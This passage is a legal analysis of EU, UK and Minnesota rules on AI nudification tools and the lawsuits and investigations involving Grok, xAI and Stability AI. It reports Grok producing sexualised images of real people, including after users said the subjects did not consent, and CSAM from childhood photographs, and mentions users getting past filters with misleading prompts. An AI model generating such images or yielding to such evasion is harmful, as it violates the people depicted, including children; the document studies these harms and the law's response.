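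Which authority enforces the rules depends on how a company is organised. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over most systems whose model comes from the same company or group, and over systems built into very large platforms. Grok on X falls into both categories. National authorities are generally responsible for small apps that run on another company's model.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another prohibition when it could enforce the existing rules more vigorously. Her objection is reasonable for X, which already had a duty to assess risks when Grok began generating images that undressed people. But that duty applies only to services much larger than a nudification app with a few thousand customers, so the AI Act's prohibition adds something new for such apps.

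Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. To enforce the ban, an authority has to identify the operator, who may be anonymous and outside the EU, or persuade the companies that supply the site to cut it off.

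## British law on chatbots, image requests and nudification tools

Britain relies on online regulation and several criminal offences, whereas the EU has a single ban. Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises certain online services under the Online Safety Act 2023. The criminal offences apply to people who create intimate images, ask for them or supply the tools to make them. The Act does little about a picture that only one user sees, so the offences matter more when images are generated privately.

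### Which services the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act applies mainly to services that let people post and share content (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing, 2026). A user-to-user service is an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared there. A search service is or includes a search engine that searches more than one website or database. Part 3 of the Act requires both kinds of service to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it.

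Part 5 covers providers that publish or display pornography on their own services, including pornography from automated tools they make available there. Their main duty is to keep children out with highly effective age checks.

Ofcom (2026) explained in February how these definitions apply to chatbots. A chatbot is entirely outside the Act if its users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. The Act may cover only some of what a chatbot produces. When a chatbot makes an image without searching the internet, the Act generally covers the image only if it is pornographic or users can share it with others on the service.

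Suppose the man in the earlier example gets the fake nude of his former colleague from a chatbot whose answers only he can see. Part 3 does not apply to the picture because no other user can encounter it, even if the chatbot searches the web for its other answers. If the picture is pornographic, the company must check that he is an adult, and he would pass because he is one. If he later posts the picture on a forum, the forum has duties to deal with it, because AI content that users share counts as user-generated content, according to the law firm Katten in *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*.

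The result is different if he tags @grok on X and the account posts the picture in reply. X is a user-to-user service, and the Act's definition of user-generated content includes content that a user makes with an automated tool. Calling the picture the user's content supports a claim to immunity under Section 230 in the United States but brings it within X's duties in Britain, so Musk's companies have a reason to describe it differently in each country.

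A nudification website that sends each picture only to the customer who ordered it is usually not a user-to-user service, though a public gallery would make it one. It probably comes under Part 5, because a site marketed for undressing people will struggle to deny that its output is pornographic. But Part 5 only protects children who might use the site. A site could check every customer's age and still turn the photographs they upload into fake nudes of women who never agreed to them.

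### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, while large numbers of Grok's images were appearing on the site, and a week later opened a formal investigation into X's Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company. Ofcom is examining whether the company properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse and CSAM, and removed such material quickly. Like the European Commission in its investigation, Ofcom does not have to decide who created any particular picture.

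Ofcom also considered investigating xAI, but concluded that the Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It could consider only whether xAI had complied with the age-check rules for pornography. If Grok made the same image on X and in the standalone service, Ofcom could examine only how X handled the one on its platform.

Data protection law does not have this limit. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces it, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. The investigation covers how Grok was developed as well as how it is used, and whether the companies had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

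In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the company's duties on illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it had found that some users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography that X's age gate should have blocked. X fixed this fault, and Ofcom stopped assessing whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

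Ofcom was still gathering evidence at that point and had not issued a provisional notice, which tells a company that Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach. It promised a further update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can also ask a court to make payment companies or advertisers withdraw from a service, or to have the service blocked in Britain.

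The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users had said the subjects did not consent. The images would be evidence against X if they came from Grok on X. If only a user of the separate app could see them, they would support a case by the Information Commissioner more strongly than one by Ofcom.

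### How much of the gap has closed

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, but they have not yet used this power. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use it, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

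The proposals cover image, video and audio generators as well as chatbots that produce text. Providers would have to assess the risk that their services produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it, and Ofcom could fine those that did not. This would extend Part 3's approach to pictures that nobody shares, since providers of private image generators currently have no such duty.

Other changes strengthen the rules for services the Act already covers. On 16 November the online safety minister laid new and amended codes of practice before Parliament. As Murray explains in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), the codes recommend that relevant services use technology to detect previously unidentified CSAM. They also recommend banning users who generate, upload or share CSAM.

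The Crime and Policing Act also provides for a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*.

The government also decided in January to make creating and requesting intimate images "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explain that platforms must act proactively against such offences and reduce the risk that people use their services to commit them. Once requesting is a priority offence, X might therefore have to deal with users' requests to @grok, even those Grok refuses.

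### Offences that apply before anyone shares a picture

Generating or possessing CSAM was already illegal, whether or not the child was real. Sharing an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent was also illegal, but making one and keeping it was not an offence until recently, as Doughty Street Chambers' *The legal response to AI generated sexual deepfakes* explains.

| Offence | Statute | Mental element | Maximum prison term | In force |
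|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent | Sexual Offences Act 2003, s. 66E | Intention to create it, without a reasonable belief in consent | 6 months, as enacted | Since 6 February 2026 |
| Requesting such an image | Same Act, s. 66F | Intention to request it, without a reasonable belief in consent | 6 months, as enacted | Since 6 February 2026 |
| Making or supplying a tool for intimate images | Same Act, s. 66I | None; the test is what a reasonable person would think the tool was for | 3 years | Since 29 June 2026 |
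| Making, possessing or supplying a CSAM generator | Same Act, s. 46A, for England and Wales | No separate requirement of intent; possessors and suppliers have a defence if they had no knowledge or cause for suspicion | 5 years | Not in August 2026; may have started since |

The offences about adults are part of the law of England and Wales. The CSAM generator offence has equivalents for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

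### The person who asks

Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create or request fake intimate images of adults without their consent. According to the solicitor Helen Holder, the prosecution must prove that the defendant acted intentionally, that the person shown did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe otherwise. It does not have to prove that anyone else saw the image or that the defendant wanted to cause distress.

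These offences mainly apply to the end user. The man in the example intentionally creates the picture by using the app, and he also asks for it. If the app refuses, he has created nothing, but section 66F could still apply because the offence is the request. He might argue that Parliament meant requests to other people, not instructions to software. If a court accepted that, he would still be liable under section 66E for any picture he obtained. Section 66F also covers someone who pays another person to make the picture.

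Charging the app's operator with creating the picture would be harder, because prosecutors would have to prove that the company intentionally created an intimate image of this particular woman. The company's computers generated the image, but its staff may not have known of the request.

The offences also leave out some of Grok's pictures. The image must look like a photograph or film of an adult in an "intimate state", which includes breasts, genitals or buttocks covered only by underwear but may not include an ordinary bikini. Ministers had left section 138 unused since the summer of 2025 and brought it into force only after the controversy over Grok, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). Users who made pictures in early January, when the number of pictures peaked, therefore did not commit the new creation offence. The older offence of sharing could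 apply to pictures that @grok posted publicly, if a court accepts that the user who tagged the account shared them.

Prosecutors ordinarily have six months to bring a minor charge. Parliament extended that limit for these offences, which helps if the woman learns of the picture late. The police still need the phone, the app's logs or a confession.

### The company that supplies the tool

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of intimate images. A thing can be a program, a data file or a service, so the offence covers an online app even if its customers never receive any software. Possessing such a tool is not an offence under this section.

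The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026) describes this as a strict liability offence. The prosecution must prove that the defendant made or supplied the thing, and that a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that it was for use as such a generator. The defendant's own intentions are not decisive. An operator could not avoid liability by calling its product an art tool if its advertisements and menus offered to undress women.

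The defendant has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the consent of the person shown. The government justified putting the burden of proof on the defendant by saying that a company knows what safeguards it used. Because the defence requires all reasonable steps, an operator that skipped a cheap and effective filter could fail even if it had several others. A notice telling customers to upload only pictures of themselves would almost certainly not be enough.

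A nudification app is the clearest case for liability, regardless of who built its model. The case against an API provider that sells general image generation to thousands of apps is weaker. It would be stronger if the provider learned that one customer ran a nudification service and kept supplying it, because the provider's knowledge is presumably part of "all the circumstances".

Hosts are exempt from liability for storing a tool that a user uploaded, provided that they did not know what it was and removed it promptly once they did. The definition of an internet service provider is broad enough to include a website that stores other people's models. But the exemption covers only storage, so a site that also runs the uploaded model and returns pictures to visitors might have to rely on its safeguards instead.

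If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or similar officer, that person is guilty too. The offence also covers conduct abroad by British nationals and companies. Foreign operators would be harder to convict, because prosecutors would have to show that they supplied the tool in England or Wales and then bring them before a court. The Home Office published its police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October, and no court appears to have interpreted the offence yet.

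### Tools for making CSAM

The offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) goes further by covering possession. It applies to a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating CSAM or making it easier to create. A user who downloads a model of this kind could be guilty before generating anything. A person who possesses or supplies such a tool has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. This defence is not available to anyone who made or adapted the tool.

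The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) wrote in May that the Crime and Policing Act would take effect on 29 June, but in August the official text still marked this offence as not in force.

The existing ban on making CSAM also kept developers from testing whether their models would produce it, as the companies in the Dutch case pointed out. The government press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes a change that allows such testing. Once developers can run these tests, they will find it harder to argue that the law prevented them from checking their safeguards.

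### Whether the bans cover general-purpose models

In February 2025, ministers announced a ban on AI tools "designed" to create CSAM and on models "optimised" for that purpose, as Jacques reported in *New laws to crack down on AI-generated child sex abuse materials* (2025). Neither offence uses the word "designed", but the enacted phrase, "made or adapted for use", has a similar focus on purpose. A general image model that can produce CSAM if someone gets around its safeguards was probably not made for that use. But a version retrained on abuse images was adapted for it, so the person who retrained it would be liable, as would anyone who knowingly passes it on.

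The offence about adult images is more open to dispute because it depends on what a reasonable person would think. The statute does not require the forbidden use to be a tool's only use. It very likely doesn't cover a general image editor with working safeguards. It might cover an editor that readily undresses real people if the company knows this and promotes the feature. The EU's ban, which uses a foreseeability test, is easier to apply to such a product.

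Offering nudity through its "spicy" mode does not by itself make Grok a prohibited tool, because nude pictures of people who do not exist are not intimate images of "a person". Prosecutors would need evidence that xAI supplied Grok for use on pictures of real people, and they could rely only on what xAI supplied after 29 June. X had announced its restrictions by then, so xAI's defence would depend on whether they worked and whether xAI could reasonably have done more.

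Releasers face a different problem with the defence, because they can add safeguards only before they publish a model. If users can easily remove every safeguard, a prosecutor might argue that the only reasonable step was not to release the model. That argument would extend the offence well beyond the nudification apps it most obviously targets, and a court would probably need strong evidence about the model's purpose before accepting it.

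### Jess Asato's claim against xAI

A civil case in London may decide whether xAI is liable for what users make with its chatbot, Grok. Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, announced on 3 June 2026 that she was suing xAI in the High Court. She alleges misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, and wants damages and a formal acknowledgement that the company acted unlawfully. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, users prompted Grok to make the images of Asato after she publicly criticised Musk and the chatbot. The material includes a video that she says showed someone chloroforming her and preparing her for a sexual assault.

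Her legal basis avoids several limits on the criminal offences. ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) refers to fake bikini images, which may not show an "intimate state" but can still contain personal data. She also does not need to prove that anyone at xAI intended to create pictures of her.

Misuse of private information requires a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the court weighs against freedom of expression. The Court of Appeal held in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that the information must be private but does not have to be true, so xAI would not have a very strong argument that an invented picture discloses nothing private about the woman it depicts.

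Asato's data protection claim resembles the Dutch foundation's case, and xAI could again argue that it only followed users' instructions. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the content possible. If the case reaches judgment, the High Court will have to address a question the Amsterdam judge could leave open, because Asato wants damages as well as an order about future conduct.

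In July she asked the court to require "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her. To comply for her alone, xAI would need to recognise her in any photograph a user uploads, which could mean processing more of her personal data. As with the Dutch order, blocking such edits for everyone would be simpler. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reported in late October that she also wanted xAI to delete the existing images. As of early December, the court appears not to have ruled on liability or on the order she requested.

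## Minnesota's ban on nudification services

HF 1606, a Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits companies from letting users make a realistic nude of a real person, even if that person agreed and nobody else ever sees the picture. The law has no equivalent of the English defence of taking all reasonable steps. The state House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. xAI sued to block the law a few days before it took effect, and on 2 October a federal appeals court paused enforcement while it appeals.

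### What the law forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service. They must not allow users to access, download or use the service to "nudify" an image, and they must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise a service that does either.

To count as nudified, an image must show an intimate part that an original, unaltered picture of an identifiable person did not show. It must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person depicted. It is unclear whether this definition covers an image generated from a name alone, without an original picture.

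The law uses a broad list of intimate parts from another Minnesota statute, covering the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). In court, the state's lawyers said the law applies if a photo of a fully clothed person is altered to show them wearing a Speedo. On that reading, it covers many of Grok's bikini pictures, which the EU's ban and the federal Take It Down Act probably do not cover.

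Suppose the man in the earlier example and his former colleague both live in Minnesota. The nudification app's operator breaks the law by letting him make the picture. She doesn't have to prove that he shared it, that he meant to hurt her or that the operator knew about the picture. He does not break this law, because it penalises only services and those who advertise them.

A woman shown in a nudified picture can sue the service's operator in her own county for up to three times her actual damages, including mental suffering. She can also ask for punitive damages, legal fees and an order to stop. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use", which pays for victim services and does not go to her. Davis and Pampuch's *Act Summary* (2026), written by nonpartisan staff of the Minnesota House, says the money goes into the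 state's victims of crime account. She still has to find out that the picture exists, and the law does not help her do that.

The app's operator is the easiest defendant. An API provider whose computers make the picture also controls a "service", though its direct customer is the app and not the man. A releaser no longer controls a model that someone has downloaded, and running a bare model may take enough skill to qualify for the exemption discussed below. An app store seems to fall outside the main prohibition, because it controls the store and not the app that makes the picture. (California has a separate rule for companies that supply nudification sites.)

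### Stopping the picture or removing it

The Take It Down Act deals with the same kind of picture at a later stage.

| | HF 1606 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| What breaks the law | Letting a user nudify a picture, doing it for the user, or advertising a service that does | Publishing an intimate image, or leaving a reported one online for more than 48 hours |
| Who is liable | Whoever owns or controls the service, and its advertisers | Whoever publishes the image, and a platform that fails to remove it |
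| Consent of an adult in the picture | Irrelevant | Normally rules out the offence |
| Knowledge | Not mentioned | Required for the crime; a platform must act once it has a valid report |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general and the person shown | Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission |

The federal removal duty applies mainly to services that exist to host users' posts. A platform that ignores it risks civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Like other takedown rules, the duty does little about a picture that only the customer has seen.

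Minnesota's lawyers made this gap central to their defence of HF 1606. Their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) compares rules on distribution to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. Removal works only if someone sees the image and the platform has a process for taking it down. To prosecute, the police must identify the user, who must be within reach of a court. The brief cites testimony that more than half of victims don't know who made the images.

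The legislature had heard from three women about a man they all knew. One told a House committee that he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account, made pornographic images and videos of her, and done the same to more than 80 other women. She did not know where the images were, so a removal request would have been little use to her.

The state's evidence that existing laws have failed is weaker. Its lawyers pointed to the tens of thousands of CSAM reports that xAI had filed in 2026. But CSAM was already illegal to make, so those reports are little evidence of whether laws on images of adults work. The Take It Down Act's removal duty had also been in effect for only about ten weeks when xAI sued, which is too short a time to judge it.

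Even the law's defenders sometimes describe it as a ban on distribution. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, calls it a ban on "the publication of AI-nudified images", although publication is not one of the law's elements.

### A woman who edits her own picture

xAI says that it already forbids users to undress real people without their consent, and that HF 1606 treats it like a company that sets out to make such pictures. It objects that the law has no exception for consent, no requirement of knowledge or dissemination, and no safe harbour for a provider that tries in good faith to prevent misuse.

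Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself in a winter coat and asks Grok to show her in a bikini she is thinking of buying. If the law treats a bikini like a Speedo, and the result is realistic, xAI has broken the law even though she consented. The attorney general could in theory seek $500,000, and the woman could also sue, although she would struggle to show damage.

xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court in August, "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. He suggested that Minnesota rewrite the law to focus on consent and distribution.

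The state replied that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one. It relied on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court considered a teacher who wanted to break a DVD's copy protection to show extracts in class. The court said she could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button. By analogy, HF 1606 removes only one way of making a picture.

That is a fair answer for someone who wants a photograph of her body as it is, but it does not help a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction, because the result can't be photographed before the surgery.

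The state also argued that such cases are rare, citing figures that around 95% of deepfakes are sexual images of people who did not consent. Those figures probably come from pictures that researchers found online, so they would leave out people who alter pictures of themselves and don't share them. That makes the figures poor evidence about a law that applies before anyone shares anything.

An exception for consent would be hard to apply, because a service can't easily tell whether the person uploading a photograph is the person in it. The service could compare the photograph with a live selfie, but it would then be collecting more personal data. The legislature may have preferred a simple rule, but it gave no reason in the text for omitting the exception.

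### A filter that fails once in a million requests

Suppose a service receives a million image requests a day across the United States, 2% of them from Minnesota, and its safeguards let through one nudified picture for every million requests. It would produce about seven such pictures a year for users in Minnesota and face a maximum penalty of about $3.5 million. The law does not specify where the user has to be. If it also covers pictures made elsewhere, the same service would produce 365 a year and could owe up to $182.5 million. A court can award much less than the maximum, but the statute does not require a lower penalty for a company with a good filter.

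xAI could argue that a provider that forbids nudification and nearly always blocks it has not "allowed" the one picture that got through. But the prohibition on nudifying an image on a user's behalf does not contain the word "allow", and it naturally describes what an image generator does. The state's brief did not offer the milder reading of "allow". It answered that xAI can evidently identify and count illegal uses of Grok and has failed to stop them.

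HF 1606 exempts a service that "requires the technical skill of a user" to nudify a picture, meaning substantial and individual technological or artistic skill in shaping the output. The exemption most obviously covers Photoshop. But if users can get past a filter only with a long series of cleverly misleading prompts, like those xAI accuses Terry Harwood of writing, the company could argue that its service requires skill too. That would be an odd result, since it would excuse the provider when the user was most determined. The exemption would not cover a plain request that got past the filter by chance.

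The EU and England ask a provider to take reasonable measures, and they accept some failures if it does. Minnesota's rule gives a provider a reason to keep improving its filter after it has reached that standard, but it may also give the provider a reason to leave. If each failure can cost $500,000 and the provider earns a few cents from each picture, switching off the editing of photographs of people in Minnesota costs less than trying to prevent every failure. xAI told the court it would have to restrict features there, and Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that it had done so before the September ruling. The state used this against xAI, arguing that the company loses little by giving up a feature it can turn off selectively.

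### Whether generating a picture is speech

xAI's case rests on the First Amendment, which limits laws that restrict speech. The state's first answer was that xAI is not speaking. In its view Grok is a tool, users do whatever speaking there is, and the law regulates what a tool can do. It cited rulings that treated code for 3D-printed guns, and software for defeating copy protection, as functional and not expressive.

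It added that xAI cannot sue on its users' behalf, because the company bans and even sues users who want to undress people. This argument is incomplete because, although xAI's interests conflict with Harwood's, they don't obviously conflict with those of the woman trying on a bikini, who is the kind of user whose speech the company says is at risk.

The state's position that xAI communicates nothing is also hard to reconcile with another part of its brief. xAI argued that Minnesota has a stronger interest in stopping pictures that people share than pictures they keep. The state answered that making the picture harms the person in it, and that Grok disseminates the picture anyway by giving it to the user who asked for it.

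If a court finds that the law regulates speech, it must decide how strictly to review it. A law that targets speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Content-neutral laws face a milder test. The state called HF 1606 neutral because it singles out no idea or viewpoint. But whether a picture breaks the law depends on what it shows, so strict scrutiny is a real possibility.

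Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) that HF 1606 would fail that test, though he has no sympathy for Musk or nudification apps. He compares it with an older Minnesota law against disseminating private sexual images without consent. The state's Supreme Court upheld that law under strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* (2020), largely because it was narrow. It covered only nonconsensual dissemination and exempted harmless cases. HF 1606 applies even if the person depicted consents or the image is never shared, and it has no exemption for news, medicine or art.

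The state's brief cites *Casillas* for the claim that nonconsensual sexual images have no constitutional protection, but the court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech. The case still helps the state by showing that a ban on such images can survive strict scrutiny, though it also shows how carefully the legislature has to write one.

The state argued that the law already exempts parody because it covers only images realistic enough to be believed. The state also said that xAI's example, a picture of a male politician turned into a shirtless strongman, is acceptable if somebody makes it without an automatic tool. This comes close to admitting that the law could cover the picture when Grok makes it.

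xAI still has a difficult case, because it is attacking the whole law before the state has enforced it. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a US Supreme Court decision, it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Minnesota can ban CSAM and obscenity, and probably realistic nudes of adults who did not agree. Those may well be most of what the law would stop. A court could therefore leave it standing and consider the shirtless politician and the bikini shopper if the state ever tried to punish a company over them.

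The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the law in February but later concluded that the final version did not balance free expression against the rights of people harmed, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026).

### What the courts have decided

Governor Tim Walz signed HF 1606 on 7 May. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank, of the federal trial court in Minnesota, refused the request on 31 July. In his *Order* (2026), Frank reasoned that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months.

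On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement for the rest of the lawsuit. A company seeking one must show it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and Frank thought the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". xAI had not disputed that Minnesota has an interest in curbing these pictures, and the legislature had seen evidence of their scale, including the CCDH estimate of Grok's output.

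Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). The state's request to dismiss the entire suit was still pending.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted xAI an injunction on 2 October. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider a company's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so it is mildly encouraging for xAI. It is harder to reconcile with the court's decision earlier in the year in *Kohls v. Ellison*, which upheld a refusal to block Minnesota's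 law on election deepfakes and required a clear showing of irreparable harm even in a First Amendment case.

The Eighth Circuit's pause on Minnesota's law may be only partial, although CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* describes the law as on hold. According to Frank's July order, xAI had asked him to bar enforcement only against xAI. If the Eighth Circuit granted the same thing, the attorney general could still act against other companies. He is also the only defendant, so the injunction may not stop a woman from bringing her own claim under the law.

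### Section 230 and the federal government

HF 1606 includes a clause that leaves Section 230's protections unchanged. The clause has little effect, because Section 230 already overrides inconsistent state laws. How far Section 230 limits HF 1606 depends on whether xAI is partly responsible for creating the pictures, an unsettled question that the Grok lawsuits also raise.

xAI does not appear to have relied on Section 230 in asking for the injunction, since the state's briefs answer only First Amendment arguments. It may yet do so, and the state has given it some help. To show that xAI is not a speaker, the state quoted xAI's description of Grok's output as pictures "that users create". It also quoted *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) on tools that help other people communicate. *Dyroff* is a Section 230 case, which the website won because its features were neutral tools. xAI could quote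 the same passages in support of immunity. Minnesota would then have to argue that Grok is a tool for First Amendment purposes and a co-creator for Section 230 purposes. Those positions are not strictly contradictory, because a machine can add the unlawful part of a picture without expressing any idea of its owner's, but they would be awkward to defend together.

The Justice Department filed a statement in the case on 18 August. It took no position on the injunction, but argued that HF 1606 reaches much further than federal law, which requires knowledge, depends on an adult's lack of consent and exempts matters of public concern. It gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's law might cover but federal law would not. The department went further in xAI's separate suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which it moved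 to join, alleging that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

States can usually set stricter rules than federal law does, unless Congress has forbidden it or the two laws conflict. The department cited executive orders calling for one national standard for AI instead of "50 discordant state ones", but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

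In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a narrower law. One, which Congress has not enacted, would stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The recommendations would still let states enforce general laws, such as those that protect children, and Minnesota could argue that HF 1606 is a general law because it never mentions artificial intelligence.

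Even if Congress adopted that wording, it might not override HF 1606. xAI would argue that nudifying the picture was the user's conduct, and Minnesota would answer that the law penalises the company for what its own service did. There might also be no unlawful conduct by a third party, because HF 1606 places no duty on the user. Someone in Minnesota who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private does not appear to commit an offence.

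## The lawsuit against xAI and Stability AI over apps built on their models

Minnesota's law applies to whoever "owns or controls" a service, so it is unclear whether it also covers the company whose model an app runs on. In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers filed a proposed class action in California against one such company, xAI. In July they added another, Stability AI, which releases the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion. As of early December, no judge appears to have ruled on whether either company could be liable, so the accounts of what the companies did are still allegations.

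### One app and two explanations

The teenagers are suing as Jane Does 1, 2 and 3. They say that a friend of one of them used a phone app to turn ordinary photographs of them into CSAM and traded the files online. Police arrested him in late December 2025.

The three teenagers' lawyers first blamed Grok. According to the March complaint, police told Jane Doe 2's mother that the app worked by accessing xAI's technology. In July the lawyers added that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Both could be true, because one app can use several models. But Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, now describes one class of people whose childhood photographs were altered through Grok and another whose photographs were altered through apps built on Stability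 AI's models. The teenagers' claims therefore seem to depend mainly on Stability AI.

The change shows how hard it can be for people harmed through a wrapper app to identify the model behind it. They can't tell from the picture which model made it, and the app's operator may hide its supplier or switch to another. The plaintiffs will probably need the operator's records to prove whose model it was.

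xAI remains a defendant in any case, because two more plaintiffs joined in July. They say that men they knew used Grok itself to make CSAM from their childhood photographs. (xAI took the name SpaceXAI that month, after merging with Musk's rocket company.)

### What each company could see and stop

| Route | Who alleges it | What the model company could see | What it could filter | What it could switch off |
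|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user works directly in Grok | Jane Does 4 and 5 | The account, the photograph, the request and the result | Requests and results | The account or the whole feature |
| An app uses xAI's model under licence | Jane Does 1 to 3, in March | The photograph, the request and the result, but perhaps not who the user is | Requests and results | The app's access |
| An app runs a copy of Stability AI's model | Jane Does 1 to 3, in July | Nothing after the download | Training data, before release | New downloads from its own pages, but not existing copies |

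Jane Doe 4's stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 images from one photograph, taken when she was about 11. xAI's computers would have processed every request. In its suit against Terry Harwood, xAI told a Texas court that it suspends accounts and reports CSAM in large numbers, so it can evidently detect some of this conduct. In January, Musk had written that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, according to The Next Web.

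US law requires a service to report CSAM that it knows about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The plaintiffs say xAI sent one report about the stepfather, in February. The report allegedly included the original photograph but left out the generated images and an IP address, which would have helped police find him. They also say xAI ignored investigators' requests for weeks. Lieff Cabraser adds that NCMEC found 90% of xAI's reports unusable because they left out information about the user.

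xAI has a partial answer. Michigan Public notes that NCMEC has criticised many companies for sending thin reports and has explained that the law did not require more. Federal law also shields companies from most lawsuits over how they carry out their reporting duties, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. The February report could still help Jane Doe 4 because it shows that xAI had noticed something about this user. If Grok went on making images for him afterwards, xAI would find it harder to say that it didn't know.

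The licensing claim has less support. The March complaint argues that the owner of a proprietary model keeps it on its own servers, since customers could otherwise copy it. If so, xAI's servers made whatever pictures a licensed app sold. The lawyers call the app a "cut-out" that let xAI profit while avoiding liability. Their main evidence that xAI licenses its image tools is the company's announcement of an API for Grok Imagine, along with a list of five customers. They do not name the app on the suspect's phone. xAI announced the API on 28 January 2026, about a month after his arrest, so the announcement is weak evidence of what his app could use in 2025.

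If the allegation is true, xAI had nearly as much control as it has over its own app. It could check each picture before returning it, or cut the app off. It might not have known the user's name, because its customer would be the app. An app could also disguise requests by rewriting them, although a check on the finished picture would not depend on the wording.

Stability AI would have had no such control over an app that ran a downloaded copy of its model. But "image-producing tools" could also mean the models that Stability AI runs on its own servers and sells access to. If the app used those, Stability AI would be an API provider like xAI, and it could not argue in its defense that it saw nothing.

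### Masha's Law and the trafficking claim

Masha's Law is a federal statute that lets victims of certain child exploitation crimes sue for damages. A successful plaintiff can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. The March complaint accuses xAI of knowingly producing, distributing and possessing CSAM on its servers.

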